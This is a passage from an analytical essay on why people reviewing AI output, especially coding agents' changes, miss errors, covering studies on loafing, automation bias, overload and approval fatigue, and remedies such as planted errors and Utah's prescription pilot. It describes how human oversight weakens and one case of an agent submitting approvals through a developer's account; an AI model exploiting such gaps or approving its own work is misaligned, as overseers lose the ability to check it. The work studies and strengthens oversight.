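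Participants would be loafing in the sense that matters for review if they found fewer unmarked faults when a colleague, a model or a filter had supposedly searched already than when no one had, even though they all expected the same number of faults. If the filter lowered effort as much as the colleague did, people wouldn't need to see their partner as a teammate in order to loaf. If only the model and the filter had the effect, trust in machines would be the better explanation. If the supposed earlier search made no difference and the share of faults found rose sharply with the error rate, the rarity of errors would explain why people missed them.

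Two additions would cover the remaining explanations. Another group would be told that the code had been checked but would see no marks. If they did better than everyone who saw marks, including those told that no one had inspected the code, the marks themselves would be the problem, either through anchoring or by drawing attention away from the rest of the code. At the end, all participants would return to the pieces they got wrong, knowing that each contains a fault and that they would earn a bonus for finding it. If they still couldn't find a fault, the miss would count as inability.

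Such a study would have to be large. Each of the four sources would need about 80 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, the average in Karau and Williams's review. Detecting the average without outliers, 0.24, would take about 270 people per source, or nearly 1,100 in total. The robot experiment had 42. Each participant would also need a lot of time if faults were rare. If one piece of code in 20 had a fault, a participant would have to review 200 pieces to encounter ten faults, which would take almost 17 hours at five minutes each. Researchers would probably have to use snippets that take a minute to read, and people may behave differently with those than with a 400-line change.

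## How people check AI-generated work

No one seems to have run an experiment like that, but several recent studies record how people check AI output. Most found that people miss many errors. None compared reviewers who thought an AI had already checked the work with reviewers who thought nobody had, so the studies are better evidence of weak checking than of its cause.

### Defects that pass the tests

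Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. For each task, participants asked a coding agent to write a function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The function had to pass automated checks before they could hand it over, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

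The researchers planned what the agent would write. In a third of the tasks, its code was correct. In another third, the code had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining third, it had a "silent" defect that passed the checks. For example, one function was supposed to subtract refunds when adding up gym members' bills, but it ignored them. Running the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

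Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so it doesn't show that they searched for almost twice as long. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a function for merging overlapping class times and resolved one of its 12 silent defects. They averaged 6.1 minutes on the billing function and resolved nine of 12.

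The researchers also traced what participants did before handing over each function, which shows how far they got in the 43 cases they missed:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a problem specific to the task, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
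| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the last 14 cases, in which people thought about what could go wrong with this particular function and still failed. Either lack of effort or not knowing what to test could explain the other 29. Skill clearly mattered, as beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced.

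The rarity of errors is not a good explanation either, since half of the functions that passed the checks at first had a silent defect. Participants didn't know this when they started. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks suited the task, and they recognized more of the defects. One participant said failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Participants may have raised their estimate of the error rate, as they should under the checking-time formula, or they may have had more practice.

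The study can't show loafing because everyone worked with the same agent and the same checks. Nobody reviewed the code believing that a person had written it, or that no tests had been run. Programmers might overlook a missing refund just as often in a colleague's code. Some interview comments do fit the idea that participants treated their own checking as redundant. One assumed that the solution was correct once the tests had passed, and another had the agent write tests and then ran them. But a third said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort, which is a reason to check less even when working alone.

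### After a visible failure

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

This looks like complacency returning after a single success. Loafing would not predict it, because the work was pooled the same way in both cases. But only six people had a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

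Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved it 39% of the time, so a recent failure seems to have helped only modestly. Most of the contrast comes from the very low figure for those six people, which is another reason for caution. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that participants resolved 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and one, total only 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%.

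### Checking figures that an AI extracted

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) reports a much larger experiment with a simpler task. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

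The researchers varied three things. Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants heard that the most accurate 10% would get a bonus of 75 pence. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of errors like a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for which emissions to count, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The programmers also found some errors much harder to recognize than others. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people were already doing what they could, or because it was small and most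 could not expect to win it.

People marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in the right value. Beck and colleagues interpret this as reduced engagement, since people missed more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though accuracy did not differ once the researchers controlled for other factors.

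This pattern suggests that people needed stronger evidence before they objected, though they may have looked just as carefully. Objecting had become more work, which means a higher *A* in the earlier formula for objecting. The same could happen to an engineer who can approve a change with one click but has to write an explanation to send it back. She could read every change as closely as before and still let more doubtful ones through.

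People judged the remaining figures the same way whether the first three were right or wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that one success is enough to make programmers complacent. But three figures are very little experience compared with the months an engineer might spend with an agent, so the result doesn't rule out complacency that builds up slowly.

### Attitudes to AI

People's existing attitudes toward AI were the best predictor of their performance in the emissions experiment. A week before the task, some participants had filled in a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favorably accepted more of its errors and were less accurate. Skeptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

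Skeptics' advantage as reviewers could depend on how common errors are. Suppose a skeptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 70% and wrongly rejects 20%. If four figures in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the skeptic judges 76% correctly and the enthusiast 74%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the skeptic judges 70.5% correctly and the enthusiast 79.5%. An employer might still prefer the skeptic in the second case, despite the lower overall accuracy, if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

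The researchers also measured attitudes rather than changing them, so skeptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect how well they check. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. And because everyone saw figures attributed to an AI, the experiment can't show whether enthusiasts made less effort than they would have without an AI.

People may trust AI output even when they are required to approve it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes with a tool for reviewing research literature that made them approve the AI's work at several points. When asked afterwards how much they trusted the AI's summaries without further checking, 35% answered 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more. The study didn't measure how carefully anyone checked.

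### When better AI leads to less checking

The best-known evidence that people check AI output less when the AI is better comes from an experiment in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, he asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each for a software engineering job. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one that they knew was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate.

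Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the AI's recommended candidate automatically.

Dell'Acqua starts from the idea that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and the checking-time formula implies the same. But in the formula, the number of escaped defects stays the same as the AI improves, as long as any checking is worthwhile, whereas the recruiters' results got worse.

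Under the formula, a more accurate AI can also lead to more escaped defects if people choose between a skim and a full read, even when they feel just as responsible for the result. In the earlier example, a skim takes five minutes, a full read takes fifteen, and the reviewer feels the whole loss. With an error rate of 6%, the full read is worth the time, and 0.3 defects escape per 100 outputs. If the error rate falls to 5%, the skim becomes the better choice, and 1.8 defects escape per 100 outputs.

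Dell'Acqua's result is consistent with loafing but doesn't require it. A better test for loafing would have given two groups of recruiters the same recommendations with the same stated accuracy, and told only one group that the AI had already examined the resumes. Recruiters without AI are a poor comparison because judging a resume from scratch is a different task from judging one that comes with a recommendation.

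Later work on hiring supports the finding that people follow AI recommendations too readily, but adds little about the cause. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, notes that in Dell'Acqua's data it was the more experienced recruiters who benefited from a weaker AI. They did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was stronger. If that holds in code review, a company can't rely on seniority to keep reviewers careful.

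Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen resumes for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of a particular race. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but when the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks around 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that the recommendations changed people's decisions. People may have made less effort, but they may also have looked at every resume and used the AI's pick to decide close calls, or assumed that it had information they didn't.

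### Approving agents' code at work

Records from software projects show how people check AI output when no researcher is watching. Most of these records come from GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. A developer or AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, and someone with permission can merge it into the project.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. Many projects also merge human work without review, so this doesn't necessarily show neglect of AI work in particular. In projects with pull requests from both, 71% of the agents' and 65% of the humans' received a review.

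AI tools did much of that reviewing. Among pull requests that received a review, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans' were reviewed only by people. But people and AI tools often reviewed the same pull request. With those cases included, people in these projects reviewed about 30% of all the agents' pull requests and 31% of all the humans', so they were about as likely to look at an agent's work as at a person's.

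About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on pull requests written by people. Someone who gives an agent a short instruction may have read its code carefully first, so this difference is weak evidence of how closely people checked it.

Studies also disagree about whether human oversight is getting weaker. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. But in *Habituation at the Gate*, people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience.

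These results could both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues see them as conflicting. Projects may have started to require human review for more changes while their regular reviewers became easier to satisfy. The reported decline in commenting is weaker evidence of reduced effort than it seems. Commenting fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most, and people who approve a change usually have less to say about it, however closely they have read it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that the link between experience and approval remained after controlling for the date and the size of the change. Simple measures of the wording of comments did not work as signs of declining effort.

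Some evidence suggests that people check AI output more carefully than human work. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Reviewers may have been stricter with the AI-generated code, or it may have needed more corrections.

Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Her role also matters for social loafing, because a developer who gave the agent its instructions may feel that the code is partly her own.

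### Who gave the approval

A recorded approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji was technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. In its strictest period, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding those from automated update tools, had such an approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account.

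Sometimes the agent was passing on a decision that Manji had made, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. Neither he nor GitHub recorded who had made each decision. This is one company with three engineers, and it relied on agents unusually heavily. Still, if other teams work this way, approval rates on GitHub partly measure what agents do. A researcher who saw Manji's account approving changes within minutes might think he had become careless, when in fact he had never opened them.

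### Passing tests as proof

At Bashi AI, most approvals that agents submitted through Manji's account went through a script that approved a change only if it passed every automated check. Developers who review code themselves often use passing tests in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

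In the interviews for Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study, one engineer said they would glance at AI-written code for anything absurd and otherwise depend on the tests, but another developer thought AI code could easily pass the tests and still be logically wrong.

As with the spell-checker, the tests become a problem if the engineer also stops looking for faults they can't detect, such as the missing refund. In the programming experiment, few participants relied on the required checks alone, but many added only another general check that was no more likely to reveal the defect. People may realize that a passing test isn't proof without knowing what better evidence would be.

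The two engineers at Bashi AI hinted at what that evidence might be. Both told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they compared a change with something outside the code they were shown. Comparing code with the original requirements takes longer than reading the code alone, and an engineer with a long queue may not have time.

### More work than hours

An overloaded reviewer, who has more work to check than time to check it, may check each output less carefully while working as hard as ever. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Gəruslu (2026) argues that AI tools make this likely. He distinguishes the work of checking and repairing AI output from the mental strain of sorting through many suggestions. He draws on eight sources, mostly practitioners' blog posts, and reports no measurements of his own.

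*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. Pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the added ones were larger. Automated tools soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

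If these reviewers were already spending all their available time on reviews, they could not have kept up their old standard however much they cared, though from outside they would look as if they had started to loaf. With an error rate of 5%, the engineer in the earlier example spends nine minutes on each change, and the formula predicts that 0.83 defects escape per 100 changes. If her load doubles but her time does not, she has four and a half minutes for each change, and the figure rises to 2.03. Because there are also twice as many changes, almost five times as many defects would escape in total.

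Nothing like that seems to have happened at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after merging. Perhaps the reviewers had time to spare, or had never caught many defects. Perhaps fewer defects reached them, because the agents had improved or the automated reviews had removed some. In the formula, the error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 2% to make up for halving the time. More defects may also have escaped without anyone noticing them yet.

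The longer waits in *Habituation at the Gate* also suggest overload. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. A reviewer wouldn't spend 13 hours reading one change, so most of this was probably time in a queue. The researchers think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but their data can't separate habituation from overload.

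Frequent approval requests can wear people down even if each takes only seconds. Coding agents ask their users for permission to run commands or change files, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. An engineer who clicks "yes" for the fiftieth time in a day might have time to read the request but no longer have the patience. This is loafing only if she reads less because she thinks the agent has already made sure the action is safe.

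A company could look for overload by comparing the same reviewer's work in busy and quiet weeks. Lack of time was probably part of the problem if she finds a larger share of defects when her queue is short, but probably not if she still skims when she has plenty of time. The comparison would work best with similar code changes whose defects are already known, because a quiet week might also bring easier code. A reviewer could also be both overloaded and loafing, if a long queue first leads her to leave the checking to the agent.

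## Arrangements meant to keep reviewers checking

A company has to match the remedy to the reason the engineer misses errors. Reminding her that she is responsible won't help much if she is tired, and a shorter queue may only give her more time for other work if she is loafing. Requiring a second person's approval addresses the risk that one reviewer overlooks something, but it can also encourage loafing.

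### A second approver

In several double-checking experiments, pairs found more than individuals, but the gain shrinks if both people overlook the same things or check less carefully. Cymek mentions two aviation studies in which two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. According to hospital interview studies she also cites, staff who double-check doses may feel less responsible, neglect the check when short of time, or defer to authority. An engineer who sees a senior colleague's approval on a change could easily defer in the same way.

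A second approval also takes time, which usually has to be taken from something else. Suppose a team has nine minutes of reviewing time per change. By the formula for checking time, with the same search efficiency as before, one person searching for nine minutes and two people searching for four and a half minutes each both find 83% of defects. But each person has to understand a change before searching it. If that takes three minutes, one reader has six minutes left to search and finds 70%, while two readers have a minute and a half each and together find only 45%, even if neither loafs.

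A second approver is more likely to help if the company adds reviewing time and hides the first approver's verdict from the second. Choosing two people who know different things also helps, since they are less likely to miss the same defects.

### A separate part for each reviewer

Dividing the check makes each reviewer's effort less dispensable. One reviewer might look only for security problems and another only for mistakes in how the code handles customers' money, so neither can assume that the other will catch what she misses. If a single reviewer works with an agent, the company could tell her which faults the tests cover and make her responsible for the rest.

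People in the loafing experiments made nearly full effort when they thought nobody else was doing their part of the task, but none of those experiments involved checking AI output.

According to the formula, two people who each spend nine minutes reviewing find 97% of defects between them, whether both check the whole change or each checks half. Dividing the change gives each person half as much to search in the same time. But if sharing the whole change makes each of them cut their time by a quarter, about as much as partners in the control-room experiment cut their checks, they find 93%. They then miss more than twice as many defects as when they divide the work.

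The formula assumes that either person could find any defect. In practice, one reviewer may be unable to spot a defect that the other would see at once, and if they divide the check, the other may never look at it. Some defects may also belong to neither reviewer's part. Like the AI coders on the sepsis program, a person assigned to security might ignore a missing refund because it lies outside her part.

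The company also needs to know which faults the tests cover. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that in a large codebase neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer lacks the evidence she needs unless the surrounding tools record it. If the company wrongly lists a fault as covered, she will follow its instructions and not check for it.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

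Anchoring and automation bias depend on seeing the machine's answer, so a reviewer can avoid them by working out her own answer first. A physician can write down a diagnosis before opening the AI's. The engineer would lose the benefit of the agent if she wrote the whole change herself, but she can decide what a correct change would have to do. For example, she could write down what a refund should do to the total before opening the gym's billing function. She would then have a test based on the requirements and independent of the agent's description.

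The blinded second inspectors in Cymek and Manzey's experiment kept up their effort, and the Dutch screening programme caught more cancers when its second readers couldn't see the first result. Both results support hiding the first answer from the second checker, though in both cases that answer came from a person rather than an AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite programming research by Kazemitabaar and co-authors, where having learners set out their reasoning before they received AI-generated code kept them engaged and prevented passive copying. Unlike those learners, who are supposed to practise the task, an engineer uses an agent so that she doesn't have to do it herself.

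The main drawback of writing down expected results first is the time it takes. If writing three takes four minutes, a nine-minute review becomes nearly half again as long. An engineer with her own idea of the right answer may also reject sound code that solves the problem in another way. Answering first does not eliminate loafing either, because she still knows that the agent has tested its work. She could write down three trivial expectations and move on.

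### Prompts that force a pause

A cheaper approach is to interrupt the reviewer with a question she must answer before approving. Designers call these questions cognitive forcing functions. They are meant to stop people from accepting an answer just because it looks plausible, so they mainly address automation bias.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two such prompts, separately and together, with 214 people online. For each of five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews, participants saw an AI system's plan and draft and rated how ready the work was to use. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After the prompt, participants rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

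The "assumptions" prompt asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of its plan. The "what-if" prompt asked participants to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants saw both prompts, and a control group saw neither and only clicked "Proceed".

People given the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work least often and people given the what-if prompt accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, which is the comparison that matters to an employer. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore holds only in comparison with the what-if prompt.

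The paper's robustness check makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers report that the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt, although in the raw figures the prompt group was more accurate. The adjusted model also shows people doing better on tasks with errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in the model, which would explain both reversals. The adjusted result would then be good evidence for the prompt, but if the coding is correct, the prompt may have made feedback less accurate.

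Dropout is another problem. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group with no prompt and only 45 in the group with the assumptions prompt. If the less patient people gave up, those who remained would look more careful even if the prompt had no effect.

The assumptions prompt at least doesn't seem to burden reviewers much. People found it less mentally demanding than the two prompts combined, and overall workload didn't differ between the groups. They rated the combination most helpful, but it had no detectable advantage in accuracy, so a company shouldn't choose a prompt by asking reviewers which one they like.

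Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a prompt might work. One person skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, until the prompt about assumptions helped them notice that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material. Others went back to source documents they had overlooked. In code review, asking what a billing function assumes about its input might lead the engineer to wonder about refunds.

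Participants answered prompts on only five tasks in an hour, and most of the tasks contained an error. An engineer who sees the same prompt on fifty changes a day and rarely finds an error could learn to answer it without thinking, just as people stop reading permission requests.

### Feedback on individual misses

Feedback makes it possible to evaluate each reviewer's work, and it can also correct a reviewer's belief that errors are rarer than they are. In the control-room experiments, partners who expected feedback on their own results checked about as much as people working alone. Programmers resolved more silent defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed.

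Cymek suggests giving second inspectors feedback or putting more emphasis on their individual accountability, partly because they may know they are making less effort. She asked members of pairs whether they had tried as hard as they would have alone. On a seven-point scale of agreement, second inspectors who could see their partner's marks averaged 5.18 and first inspectors averaged 6.12, a difference just short of statistical significance. If people choose to do less, giving them a reason to do more may help. The people who followed the robot didn't seem to realize that anything was wrong, so they would first need to see what they had missed.

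Ordinary feedback in code review is too slow and patchy to keep reviewers checking carefully. A long run of uneventful releases may even strengthen the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare. Useful feedback has to include some errors, and planting them is the surest way to provide them.

### Planted errors

Software at airport checkpoints sometimes adds a fake threat to the X-ray image of a real bag. Cymek describes this practice, threat image projection, as a way to increase the detection of real threats, which are extremely rare. A company could do something similar with code by using a tool to insert bugs into some of the agent's changes. The tool would record where each bug was and, after the engineer approved or rejected the change, show her whether she had found it. It would then have to remove every inserted bug before release.

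Planted errors address several causes of poor checking at once. They make errors less rare, let the company measure how well a reviewer checks, and show the reviewer that code can pass the tests and still be wrong. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and his colleagues tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that result is the closest evidence for planted errors in this line of research. Planted errors won't help a reviewer who lacks the skill to find them, and they add to the workload of one who is already short of time.

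The checking-time formula gives a rough estimate of how much reading time planted errors add. Suppose 5% of changes have a real defect, the tool plants one in another 5%, and the engineer minds missing either kind equally. She will then read each change for about three and a half minutes longer, or 58 hours per 1,000 changes. If she previously felt only half of the loss from an escaped defect, the number of real defects that escape falls from about 17 to 8 per 1,000 changes. At ten hours of lost work each, that saves 83 hours. If she already felt the whole loss, the number falls from about 8 to 4, which saves only 42 hours, less than the extra reading takes. Planting errors therefore saves time overall only when people are checking too little.

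### Estimating how many errors escaped

Planted errors also let a company estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. Suppose she catches 30 of 50 planted errors and, over the same period, 12 real ones. Her detection rate for planted errors is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 73%. If she caught real errors at the same rate, about 20 were present (12 divided by 0.6) and she missed about 8.

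The estimate is rough, because about 4 errors escaped if the reviewer's detection rate was 73%, and about 14 if it was 46%. By luck, she might also have caught a few more or fewer of the same errors on another day. Even if her rate were exactly 60%, catching 12 real errors would be compatible with about 2 to 17 escapes. Narrowing the range takes many more planted errors, and at one in every 20 changes, even the first 50 require 1,000 changes.

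All of this assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If they aren't, the 60% says little about the real ones:

| Share of real errors she actually finds | Real errors present | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 3 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 40% | 30 | 18 |
| 20% | 60 | 48 |

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones in many cases, and the company will then overestimate its reviewers. In the emissions experiment, the detection rate was 82% for slips like a mistyped digit and 31% for broken reporting rules. Suppose a company planted mistyped digits while its AI was breaking reporting rules, and its reviewers caught 12 of the real errors. The company would estimate that about 3 had escaped, but the true number would be about 27.

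The company can reduce this problem by copying its planted errors from defects that escaped review in the past and by estimating a separate detection rate for each type. It can't remove the problem, because it can't plant a kind of error that nobody has recognized yet. The 60% also measures her checking only while the company is planting errors. Once it stops, errors become rarer again and her detection rate may fall.

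### Fewer changes, read more closely

A shorter queue can reduce reviewers' overload and tiredness. If the company can't hire more reviewers or slow its agents down, it can have people read a sample of the changes closely and rely on automated checks for the rest.

Random sampling is a good way to measure how often the agent is wrong, but it sometimes catches fewer errors than a quick check of every change. Suppose the engineer has 90 minutes for 20 changes. If she can start searching immediately, she will find 59% of the defects by spending four and a half minutes on each change. She will find 42% by spending nine minutes on each of ten changes, because half of the defects are in changes she never opens. But if she needs three minutes to understand each change first, she will find 26% by checking all 20 and 35% by checking ten. Sampling therefore makes more sense for long or unfamiliar changes,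 where a quick look finds few defects.

She can do better than choosing at random if she knows where errors are more likely or more harmful. Changes that touch payments or delete data should get a close reading before changes to the wording of a help page. Some picks should still be random, or the company will never find out if its idea of a safe change is wrong.

When only a sample of changes is reviewed, no person sees the rest. Sampling also doesn't directly address loafing on the changes that a reviewer does read. She might check those a little more carefully if she knows that nobody else will look at them, but a company that lets most changes through unread could also give her the impression that reading doesn't matter much.

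### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already used similar stages for an AI system that renews prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review that system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000.

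Accounts of the acne pilot differ in detail. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. In the last stage, according to the article, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The stages mainly prevent overload, because the physicians' work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of patients. Reviewing every case with a side effect also helps offset the rarity of errors, since those cases are more likely than others to contain an error. If two physicians work independently in the first stage, neither can rely on the other's verdict, though each still knows there is a second reviewer.

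Another safeguard is to restrict what the AI can prescribe, which limits the harm from errors that reviewers miss. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot's system can choose only from preapproved treatments, covers no oral medication and excludes severe acne.

The pilot does less to counter anchoring, automation bias and complacency. Physicians see the AI-generated prescription when they decide whether to approve it, and nothing in the company's description of the stages requires them to choose a treatment first. They may also grow complacent, since the company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

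Responsibility is clearer for the company than for the physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. This gives the company a reason to want careful reviews, but no one can tell from it how carefully a particular physician checks.

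Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft Utah legislation that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot includes meaningful review. The later stages can still reveal that the system has gotten worse, but they can't stop a bad prescription from going out.

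The pilot's biggest weakness is its criteria for moving to the next stage. ABC News reports that the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement with physicians. But agreement also rises when physicians check less. If 8% of the system's prescriptions are wrong, physicians who catch every error will agree with only 92%, and the pilot will not advance. If they catch only half the errors, agreement will be 96%, which is high enough to meet the requirement for moving to a stage with less supervision.

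The company could find out which is happening by adding invented patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage. If the physicians approved half of the wrong prescriptions, the state would have good reason to doubt a 96% agreement rate on the real ones.
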